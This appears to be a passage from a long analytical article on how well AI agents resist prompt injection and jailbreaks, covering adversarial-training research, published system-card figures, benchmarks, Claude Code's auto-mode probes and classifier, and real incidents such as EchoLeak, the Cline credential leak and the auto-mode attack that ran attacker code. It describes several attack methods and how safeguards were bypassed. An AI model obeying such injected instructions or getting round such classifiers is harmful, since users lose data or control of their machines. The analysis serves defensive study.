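A developer who trains on thousands of successful attacks may have far fewer distinct ones. He, Wang and colleagues investigated this in *PIPETTE* (November 2026) with two published attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith. Both use reinforcement learning and try to avoid repeating attacks, but they check variety by comparing wording. An attacking model can pass this check by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text. For example, it can tell one agent after another that the user's task is already finished, in slightly different words each time.

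The researchers ran both programs against two small models on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on more tasks and collected more attacks. They then trained fresh copies of each model on each program's attacks, either by reinforcement learning or by having the model copy safe actions recorded earlier. They tested the trained models on 40 new tasks with three attacks not used in training. They also built an attack program, PIPETTE-Red, which sorts successful attacks by technique and earns an extra reward when an attack doesn't fit its earlier techniques.

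The table gives the number of tasks hijacked by the most successful of the three attacks.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B: attacks collected | 4,282 | 7,132 | 8,299 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Copying safe actions | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
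| Llama 3.1 8B: attacks collected | 1,671 | 1,783 | 2,112 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Copying safe actions | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

Press coverage focused on the first comparison, in which the model trained on the larger collection did worse. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that this happened in three of four tests, but warns that the tests were small and that the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks already worked. The evidence that training on more attacks can do harm is weaker than this result suggests. For Llama, the two collections were almost the same size, and the results differed by only one or two tasks. For Qwen, the model trained on the larger collection did worse with one training method and slightly better with the other. A model that did worse than one trained on the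 smaller collection may still be better than a model with no such training.

The case for variety is more convincing. PIPETTE-Red produced the largest collection, and models trained on it did best in all four comparisons, so a large collection is no handicap if it contains enough different techniques. He and colleagues also measured how well the techniques in each collection explained a family of attacks that none of the programs had seen. Coverage stopped improving early for RL-Hammer and PISmith but kept rising for PIPETTE-Red. A language model made these judgements, though, and nobody has checked them against human judges.

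There is also some evidence that training a model against some attacks can make it more vulnerable to others. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites an experiment that added attacks based on two templates to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. The paper also cites a case from Anthropic, in which training a model to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions hidden in text that a user had pasted, apparently because the model had learned to be suspicious only of certain sources.

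Training can also make a model less useful. When He and colleagues trained Llama to copy safe actions in response to RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. Their own training method avoided this drop by scoring each token the model produced, so the model could learn which part of its response had gone wrong. Models trained with the complete system completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

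### Meeting a new attacker

He and colleagues tested the complete system against attackers that revised their injections over about 250 attempts. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0% and 10% on the three models. Before the training, it had been 92.5% on OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B.

One of these attackers used Nasr and colleagues' evolutionary search, but with a model of only 4 billion parameters writing the injections instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. This version hijacked an undefended Llama 3.1 8B in only 17.5% of scenarios, whereas Nasr and colleagues had broken an undefended Llama 3.3 70B in all of theirs. The models and tasks differ, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the attacker, but a stronger one might well do better against the new defence. The researchers acknowledge this, and add that a single round of training can't reveal weaknesses that the training creates.

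Damianakis and Psounis built an attacker that needs no training. It tries a published list of 132 ways to phrase an injection, then reworks the ones that failed. Against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B, a current open model, a standard fixed attack succeeded in 10% of AgentDojo scenarios and this attacker succeeded in more than 70%. A year after *The Attacker Moves Second*, the two kinds of test still gave very different results, at least for this model.

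Even a good adaptive attacker can overlook a weakness. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which an attacker had 150 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood it in 60% of scenarios. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, disguising the injection as part of the conversation's own structure, the model withstood it in only 36%. An ideal attacker free to choose any method would do at least as well as one confined to a single method, because it could always choose that method. The first attacker evidently spent too many attempts on other techniques, so its results made the model look safer than it was.

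A stricter test of GPT-5.6 would therefore use a new attacker, trained against the finished model and preferably built by people who had not seen GPT-Red's methods. Such tests are expensive. Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5 but left out the strongest models available, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, because running several attackers for hundreds of attempts per scenario would have exceeded their budget.

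## Repeated-attempt results published for current models

The companies that build the strongest models can afford to attack them hundreds of times per scenario, which Damianakis and Psounis could not. Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their results in system cards. The detailed figures are easy to misread because each company chooses its own attackers, scenarios and safeguards, and changes them from one model to the next.

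### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 5

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. VentureBeat reported that prompt injections failed every time when the model worked as a coding agent, even with 200 attempts. When it operated a computer through the graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, an injection succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards on. The last two figures match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14.

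The next table adds Opus 4.8 (May 2026) and Opus 5 (July 2026), using results Anthropic published with Opus 5. It gives the share of scenarios in which at least one of 200 attempts succeeded without safeguards.

| | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0% | 57.5% | 32.5% |
| Computer use | 78.6% | 50.0% | 7.1% |

Each model looks safer than the one before in computer use, but Opus 4.8 looks far worse than Opus 4.6 in coding. The pattern is even stranger with Opus 4.5 included, since attacks succeeded in 10% of its coding scenarios and none of its computer-use scenarios. It seems more likely that the attacker changed than that the models' robustness rose and fell like this. Anthropic had promised stronger attacks after Opus 4.5, and Gray Swan designed Shade to keep getting better at finding weaknesses. So we can't safely compare figures from different cards. The comparison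 between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is fairer because Anthropic reports their results side by side in the same tests.

Developers have to change their tests as models improve. According to hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a single attempt worked against Claude Mythos Preview 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's older Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and the rate was still near zero after 100 attempts. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark, on which its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases.

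OpenAI has dropped some of its own tests for the same reason. It described several others as saturated after its latest model scored above 97% on them, The Hacker News (2026) reported. Such tests can be too easy to rank new models, but a 3% failure rate still gives a persistent attacker a good chance of breaking a model.

### A benchmark shared between companies

Anthropic's replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, which Gray Swan built with the British and American governments' AI institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. It has 28 scenarios in which agents write code, use tools or operate a computer. A successful attack makes the agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or sending money. The benchmark's 1,130 attacks come from a competition like the one Dziemian and colleagues studied, and were chosen because they tended to work on more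 than one model.

| Model | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

With a single attempt, the attack success rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 3.1% for Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. An attacker was more likely to succeed with one attempt against Sol than with 15 against Opus 5. Small differences in the table mean little. The Decoder reports 2.8% for Claude Fable 5, which has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but stricter safeguards against misuse.

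If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would succeed about 3% of the time. The same calculation for Sol gives 38%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the successes cluster in a few scenarios. Across 28 scenarios, an average of 2.0% could mean that attacks never succeed in 27 of them and succeed more than half the time within 15 attempts in the other. An operator whose agent does that kind of work would then face a much higher risk than the average.

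The benchmark is also a fixed set of attacks that people wrote before Opus 5 existed. In the earlier competition, attacks that worked on weak models rarely worked on strong ones, so a set made up largely of such attacks would make the strongest models look more robust than they are.

Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public services, which may have included some. This complicates the comparison between companies, but it doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, since if anything it should have helped the rivals. Gemini 3.1 Pro was at a disadvantage because it was one of the models that the people who wrote the injections attacked while writing them. Anthropic therefore warns against comparing Gemini's result with the others.

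The GPT-5.6 models rank differently in OpenAI's own indirect injection tests, where the average attack success rate per attempt was 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Luna did best in these tests but worst on the shared benchmark, where attackers succeeded more than twice as often against Luna as against Sol. Both results can be right because the tests use different attacks and count different things, but someone choosing between these models on OpenAI's figures alone would not have known about Luna's poor result on the shared benchmark.

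### Few successes, many broken scenarios

For Opus 5, Anthropic also tested coding, computer use and web browsing separately. Shade made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer-use scenarios. Professional human testers supplied the attacks for the browser test, which had 129 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Each cell gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended reasoning.

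| Model | Coding (40 scenarios) | Computer use (14) | Browser (129) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, 23 | 7.14%, 7 | 31.5%, 81 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45%, 8 | 0.82%, 4 | 29.7%, 71 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, 7 | 2.25%, 4 | 0.93%, 9 |
| Opus 5 | 0.56%, 13 | 0.54%, 1 | 3.70%, 11 |
| **With safeguards** | | | |
| Opus 4.8 | 2.09%, 15 | 5.11%, 8 | 0.08%, 1 |
| Mythos 5 | 0.41%, 11 | 0.46%, 3 | 0%, 0 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.09%, 5 | 1.46%, 4 | 0%, 0 |
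| Opus 5 | 0.18%, 4 | 0.25%, 1 | 0%, 0 |

In coding, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes, and they were enough to break 13 of the 40 scenarios.

The size of the improvement depends on which of these two measures is used. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the attempt-level rate in coding fell by a factor of more than 12, while the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. We should expect this difference with 200 attempts. If training reduces the chance of success in a scenario from 10% to 2% per attempt, an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeds 98% of the time. The improvement therefore protects people much more against attackers who get a few attempts than against those who get hundreds.

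In computer use, the two measures diverge in the opposite direction. Opus 5 had about the same attempt-level rate as in coding, but all 15 or so successes came from a single scenario. Roughly 7.5% of attempts there worked, so an attacker would need about nine for an even chance of success, not the 128 implied by the overall rate of 0.54%. No attempt succeeded in the other 13 scenarios, which were each attacked 200 times. That is a good result, but the sample is small. If the scenarios are treated as a random selection, one breached scenario in 14 is compatible with a true share of vulnerable scenarios of up to about 30%.

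Some of the differences are noise. With probes on, the share of attempts that succeeded against Mythos 5 in coding fell slightly, but the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. The probes probably didn't make the model easier to attack. When each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, 200 attempts break a scenario only 63% of the time, so a second run of the same test will break a somewhat different set of scenarios. Anthropic makes a similar point about Opus 5 in computer use without extended reasoning, where the rate with probes on was 0.43%, up from 0.39%, because of one additional success in 2,800 attempts.

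The coding attacker had practised on the same 40 scenarios, but against earlier models. Few real attackers have the advantage of knowing the scenarios beforehand. However, the attacker had learned its methods on models with different weaknesses, and it might find more weaknesses in Opus 5 if Gray Swan trained it against that model. GPT-Red's results against GPT-5.6 have a similar limitation. Because these effects work in opposite directions, it is hard to say whether 13 out of 40 is too high or too low.

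No model did best in every setting. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in coding and in the browser, but worse in computer use and on the shared benchmark. Mythos 5 came second on the shared benchmark, but almost a third of the attempts against it in the browser succeeded. Extended reasoning reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%, but raised it in the browser from 17.8% to 31.5%. Resistance to prompt injection seems to depend a great deal on where the injected text appears and what the agent is doing, so a good result in one setting is weak evidence about another.

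### How auto mode works

The claim that Opus 5 is nearly immune comes from the browser results with safeguards. Those tests used auto mode, Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, which combines the probes that check incoming material with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions.

In the coding product Claude Code, auto mode replaces most of the permission requests that a user would otherwise have to approve. It became the default for new sessions on 14 August 2026. *Prompt Injection Experiments with Opus-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, 2026) explains that when Opus 5 is the agent, Sonnet 5 acts as the classifier and rates how severe each action is. A strict rule always blocks some actions, including sending private data outside. The classifier sees the proposed actions but not the material the agent has read, because that material could contain an injection aimed at the classifier.

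Suppose a web page contains hidden text telling the agent to upload the user's tax return to an unfamiliar site. The probes may detect the text. If they miss it and the model follows the instruction, the classifier still checks the request to send a private file to an unfamiliar site. The page's wording can't influence that check because the classifier doesn't see the page. For the same reason, the classifier can't determine whether the user or the page prompted an action. If the hidden text asks for something that people often want, such as archiving an email, the action may look normal.

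Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat both layers independently. If the layers are independent, their failure rates multiply. With invented figures, if the probes miss 10% of injections, the model follows 4% of those, and the classifier misses 10% of the resulting actions, then 0.04% of attacks succeed. This is too optimistic if the same attacks tend to pass every layer, as a politely worded injection that asks for an ordinary-looking action might.

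In the browser test, auto mode made far more difference than the choice of model. Without safeguards, about 383 of 1,290 attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and about 48 against Opus 5. With auto mode on, none succeeded against either. Against Opus 4.8, successes fell from about 406 to one. The result for Opus 5 with auto mode on is therefore mainly evidence about auto mode, and the test can't show which model is more resistant when no attempts succeed against either.

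The table also leaves out a configuration that people use, Claude Cowork with auto mode off. Anthropic ran the browser test in Cowork, which always has probes, but excluded this setting because it wanted to compare the bare model with its safest configuration. With auto mode off, the rate is presumably between zero and 3.70%. In the other tests, probes alone reduced successful attacks against Opus 5 by about two-thirds in coding and about half in computer use.

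### What 1,290 failures can exclude

What we can conclude from zero successes depends on what we assume about the scenarios. If every attempt in every scenario has the same independent chance of success, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that this chance is below about 0.23%. At 0.23%, an attacker would have a 50% chance of at least one success after about 300 attempts and a 90% chance after about 1,000.

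In the coding test with probes on, only 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, but Shade still broke 4 of 40 scenarios. A browser agent with the same per-attempt rate would have about a 10% chance of resisting all 1,290 attempts. The browser result is better than the coding result, but it doesn't rule out a similar weakness.

If the scenarios differ, as they clearly do without safeguards, the result rules out less. Each scenario faced only ten attempts, and ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% per attempt for any one scenario. None of the 129 scenarios was broken, which puts the share of similar scenarios that ten attempts could break below about 2.3%. That bound is useful to someone who expects ten attempts, but it doesn't show how many scenarios 200 attempts would break.

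All 1,290 attempts against Opus 5 without extended reasoning also failed. Pooling the two runs would halve the upper bound on an attempt's chance of success, to about 0.12%. But both runs used the same 129 scenarios, so the bound for new scenarios would not change.

These bounds apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. The testers were professionals, and Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent would always see the injection and kept them out of training, so the attacks were far from trivial. But the card doesn't state whether the testers could study auto mode and revise their attacks against it. That matters because Nasr and colleagues' program did better against MELON once it had a description of the defence. Auto mode let through none of 720 attempts in a separate test that Anthropic commissioned, but *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (wunderwuzzi, 2026) later reported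 an attack that worked 60% to 80% of the time in a small sample.

The test therefore supports a narrower claim than near-immunity, namely that auto mode blocked everything a skilled team tried in ten attempts per scenario.

### Anthropic's models since July

Anthropic has released several models since Opus 5. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, calls the model Anthropic's most robust to date on the shared benchmark, which would put it ahead of Opus 5. In October, *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a large improvement for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick and repetitive work. Anthropic's November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also has a section on prompt injection, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

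Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and described it in *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic is more cautious in the system card, where it reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test included, but is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. A model can therefore improve on every published injection test and still be worse in a way those tests don't measure.

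The same card reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic uses in its products, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. The user is the attacker in those tests, so the result concerns misuse and jailbreaks more than prompt injection. Better resistance to prompt injection doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse malicious users more often.

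### OpenAI's figures for GPT-6

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's own tests of indirect injection, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate per attempt therefore fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. Against direct injection, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99% of attacks.

Gray Swan also tested the model on 1,810 attacks from its public competitions. Within 15 attempts, the success rate was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. That is a reduction by a factor of about three, much smaller than the factor of 18. Part of the difference comes from how success is measured. In a scenario where almost every attempt used to succeed, at least one of 15 may still succeed even after the success rate per attempt has fallen a lot. Training may also explain some of the difference. OpenAI trained GPT-6 against an automated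 attacker in the style of GPT-Red, and its internal tests use GPT-Red's attacks, so the model may be better prepared for those than for Gray Swan's.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% are not directly comparable because they come from different sets of attacks. Sol was tested on both sets, and the attack success rate was 20.0% for Anthropic's 1,130 attacks and 27.0% for OpenAI's 1,810. OpenAI's attacks may therefore be harder to resist, although differences in safeguards could also have contributed. Relative to Sol, attacks succeeded a tenth as often against Opus 5 and about a third as often against Astra. This suggests that Opus 5 is about three times harder to break than Astra, even though Astra was tested with safeguards and Opus 5 without them. That estimate assumes the ratios would carry over from one set to the other, so it is unreliable until someone tests both models on the same attacks.

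OpenAI also reports jailbreaks by number of attempts. Attackers hold a conversation with the model and adjust their strategy to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of n attempts, so the pass rate is 1 − ASR@n. Astra had a higher pass rate than earlier models. OpenAI kept these attackers out of training and describes them as quite different from the ones it trained on, so the result is more informative than it would be with GPT-Red as the attacker. The tests don't include the classifiers that OpenAI adds in its products.

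### Who does the testing

Figures for Google's models are harder to compare with these. According to SecurityWeek, Google DeepMind in 2025 measured an adaptive attack that generates many injections, discards the weak ones and develops the rest. In an email scenario, it succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Google has replaced both models, and its newest is Gemini 4. Google has since described how it continuously looks for new attacks on its Workspace products and updates their defences, but customers can't learn from that description how often attacks succeed.

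A company that tests its own model chooses the attacker, how long the attacker can try, and which configurations to leave out. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing unfavorable results, including those where Sonnet 5 outperforms the more expensive Opus 5 and those where probes make no visible difference.

Outside companies can help, but they have their own interests. Gray Swan sells automated testing tools, including one that Anthropic uses. The shared benchmark is more credible than a ranking that a security company produces alone, because government institutes are involved. Such a company's ranking is a useful lead, but it needs confirmation from someone who doesn't sell security products.

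Live bug bounties avoid some of these problems. They pay outsiders to find attacks that work on the finished model, which removes the doubt about attackers trained on older models. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 included a bounty covering several kinds of use. Anthropic was still setting up the bounty for Opus 5 when it published that model's card, so the tables that prompted talk of near-immunity did not include bounty results.

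## Evidence from systems in use

People also attack products uninvited, outside any bug bounty, some to expose weaknesses and some to steal. The few public cases involve products with access to real files, and some include kinds of attack that the published tests left out.

### The attack on auto mode

In August 2026 Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who publishes as wunderwuzzi, described an attack he had tested himself on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode. The attacker controlled only a website. When the user asked Claude to summarise the site, Claude ended up running the attacker's code on the user's computer. Rehberger's code only opened the calculator, a standard harmless demonstration, but a criminal's code could have stolen files or passwords.

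Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that one version of the attack worked in three of five runs, and that two configurations of a second version worked in three of five and four of five. That makes 10 successes in 15 runs, a small sample that is compatible with a true rate from about 38% to 88%. Two weeks earlier, veganmosfet had got Opus 5 to run untrusted code in auto mode in 6 of 10 trials. Both success rates are far above the rate of zero that Anthropic had published after commissioning a test from the company Trajectory Labs.

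| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 72 | Variants of one attack |
| Attempts on Opus 5 in auto mode | 720 | 15 |
| Model or product the attacks were designed for | Opus 4.7 | Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode |
| What counted as success | An irreversible action that could harm the user | The attacker's code runs |
| Successes | 0 | 10 |

One reason for the difference is that Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) points out that every model in the test therefore faced unfamiliar attacks. That makes the comparison between models fairer, but it also means the attacks were not adapted to Opus 5. They were not weak in general, since 19% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with its safeguards off and 5.8% with OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode on. Against Anthropic's latest models,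 only 0.09% succeeded even without auto mode. If that average covers the three Claude models in the test, it represents about two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop, so the test could not show how well it would stop a better attack.

Rehberger's attack also differed from an ordinary injection, which gives the model instructions to follow. His website arranged obstacles so that each step towards danger looked like a sensible way to finish the summary. Claude refused to run a suspicious program that the site supplied, but Rehberger had planned for this, and the alternative Claude chose triggered his code. In such a case, a probe for hidden instructions may find none, and a classifier that checks proposed actions may flag none of them.

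Willison (2026) first described the case as prompt injection. He then accepted a reader's objection that Claude never followed malicious instructions from the site, and called it a "confused environment attack". On that reading, the attack falls outside the definition of prompt injection used here, and the zero could still be accurate for attacks that meet the definition. The user is harmed either way, because the attacker's code runs on their computer.

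Even if Trajectory Labs had included Rehberger's attack as a 73rd scenario and it had worked two-thirds of the time, the overall success rate would have been only about 0.9%.

In a few runs, Claude noticed the malicious program and tried to shut it down, but auto mode's classifier blocked the command, even though it had allowed the steps that started the program.

Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour was working as designed, according to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*. In his paraphrase, Anthropic said that it offers auto mode for convenience and that the mode's "best-effort classifier" does not guarantee security. Crosley adds that Anthropic closed his report as "Informative". The Next Web found no public response from the company, and no specific repair has been reported. Anthropic had warned in its August announcement that auto mode does not eliminate risk, and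 it recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves. But Boris Cherny of Anthropic had written that layered defences could reduce the success of unseen injections to approximately zero. Customers who read only Cherny's statement could reasonably have expected more than a best-effort classifier.

There is still a good argument for auto mode, because the usual alternative is a person clicking "approve", and Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but the gap is very large. Auto mode can be much safer than a tired user and still fail against an attack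 designed for it.

The problem extends beyond Anthropic. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes a proof of concept that worked against both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on models including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The attacker spreads injections through the source code of a software library. When a programmer asks the agent to check the library for security flaws, the agent runs the attacker's code. Both products were in their automatic approval modes with standard settings. People who use agents for defence are especially exposed to this attack because the task requires inspecting untrusted code.

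### Two breaches of working products

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's emails and documents to answer employees' questions. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed it in June 2025 (CVE-2025-32711). The attacker only needed to send an employee an email, and the employee didn't have to click on anything. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with confidential material, follow the attacker's instructions in the email, and send the material to the attacker.

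To show that EchoLeak could cause serious harm, the researchers had to get past several defences, including a filter that Microsoft had built to detect injections. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it reported that no customers had been affected. Outsiders can't check that statement, but they have no evidence against it.

In February 2026, an attack reached users of Cline, a coding assistant. Cline used an AI agent to sort bug reports that anyone could submit on its public project page. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that a malicious report could hijack this agent and expose the credentials used to publish Cline's software. Within days of his disclosure, somebody used a stolen credential, apparently obtained through the same weakness, to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. People downloaded it about 4,000 times in roughly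 eight hours.

The unauthorised version installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, without asking. OpenClaw is a legitimate program, so the known harm was an unwanted installation and the work of removing it. An attacker with the same access could have delivered software that stole passwords. Cline published a clean version and revoked the credential. The people affected had installed an update from a company whose agent had read a suspicious document, though they had not given such a document to an agent themselves.

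### The constitutional classifier challenge

In jailbreaks, the attackers are users, and companies can invite many of them to try. Anthropic did this in February 2025 with its constitutional classifiers, filters that check both prompts and answers. It had trained them on artificial examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. None of the 183 testers invited to attack an earlier prototype found a universal jailbreak, but that prototype blocked too many harmless requests to be practical. The public challenge used a version that blocked far fewer of them.

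The challenge had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons that the system should refuse to answer. In a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 conversations with the system. Four people passed all eight levels. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used a method that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two combined several narrower methods. Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

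This result was unusually informative because Anthropic published both how many people tried and how many succeeded. Almost 99% of participants failed, but the system was not immune. A single successful participant could have posted the universal jailbreak for everyone else to use.

Anthropic reports that teams from the American and British AI institutes later got past its safeguards too, using a system they built to refine a weak jailbreak automatically until it became an effective universal one. Anthropic used the result to improve its defences. Computer Weekly reports that the British institute found a way past each system it tested.

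The successor, Constitutional Classifiers++, followed in January 2026. The original output filter judged answers in isolation, which let attackers disguise them. The new system reads each answer with the conversation that led to it, so one condition of Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about coded answers no longer holds. It also uses probes on the model's activations, and it runs a more compute-intensive classifier only on suspicious conversations. In about 1,700 hours of testing, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The classifiers refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

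### The dispute over Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that covered more subjects than before. When the classifiers detect a request about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers it instead. Anthropic reported at launch that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, but that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test.

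Within days, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny posted screenshots of answers on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, along with what was supposedly Fable's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Schneier (2026) presented the bypass as fact in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*.

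Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that some of the answers did not come from Fable 5, perhaps because Opus 4.8 had taken over, and that the rest contained general, publicly available information. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which Anthropic acknowledged is possible with nearly every language model. But the classifiers that cover the most dangerous subjects operate separately, and Anthropic reviewed recent use and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed them to obtain dangerous material.

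Anthropic was judging a claim against its own product, and outsiders cannot check which model wrote each answer. But independent tests are consistent with its account. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in 1,500 combinations of known methods, although it tested after Anthropic had strengthened the classifiers. Franco obtained individual harmful answers on up to 5% of requests. Pliny could well have obtained some harmful answers without a method that worked across a whole forbidden area.

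A second bypass had much larger consequences. Amazon researchers found they could prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A US official confirmed the order to Bloomberg (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality immediately, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

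In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic called the finding narrow and objected that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. It also wrote that it knew of no bypass that had led to a harmful result. It later found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

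The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker might still get through occasionally, but Anthropic says the resulting answers lack the detail needed for an attack. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless programming work. The response to the jailbreak caused the documented disruption in this case, leaving customers without the models for nearly three weeks.

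The safeguards behind these results also block harmless requests. At launch, Fable 5 handed over most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut biology handovers by about 85%. A system that avoids a whole subject is easier to protect than one that tries to answer the harmless questions, so the absence of a universal jailbreak in June doesn't show how well the more permissive version will resist attack.

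### Bad answers, leaked instructions and universal jailbreaks

Much of the disagreement about Fable 5 came from using one word for very different events. A single bad answer shows that the safeguards failed on one request. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, published by FAR.AI, some requests are much easier to jailbreak than others, which is why people can post toxic answers from a new model soon after its system card makes it look robust. How much such an answer matters depends on what it contains, but many tests count an insult and a working recipe for a nerve agent as one success each.

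A leaked system prompt shows how a developer has instructed a model, which may help an attacker plan, but the leak doesn't itself make the model answer forbidden questions. Anthropic publishes its system prompts and doesn't try to stop Claude from revealing them. A leak could matter more to another company if its prompt contained confidential information.

A universal jailbreak is the most serious of these because the attacker does not need to find a new jailbreak for each question. Someone planning a cyberattack needs help with many steps, and a jailbreak that works for only one of them may be of little use.

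Anthropic has drafted a five-level scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The rating depends on how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools automatically gets the lowest rating. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious, but the same discovery today would be harmless because every security scanner can now detect the flaw.

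The scale would help distinguish Pliny's screenshots from a real emergency. Troublingly, it would also rate the same jailbreak as less severe whenever another company releases a capable model with weak safeguards. That may be a fair measure of the extra danger from one product, but it doesn't show whether the total danger is acceptable.

A published jailbreak has not necessarily been repaired, and repairs are hard to confirm from outside. On 5 December 2026, iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) reported a security researcher's complaint that a jailbreak of Anthropic's chatbots still worked and that the company didn't answer emails about it. The researcher had described several ways around the chatbots' protections in July, with colleagues from a security group at the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre. This is only the researcher's account.

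### How common are attacks?

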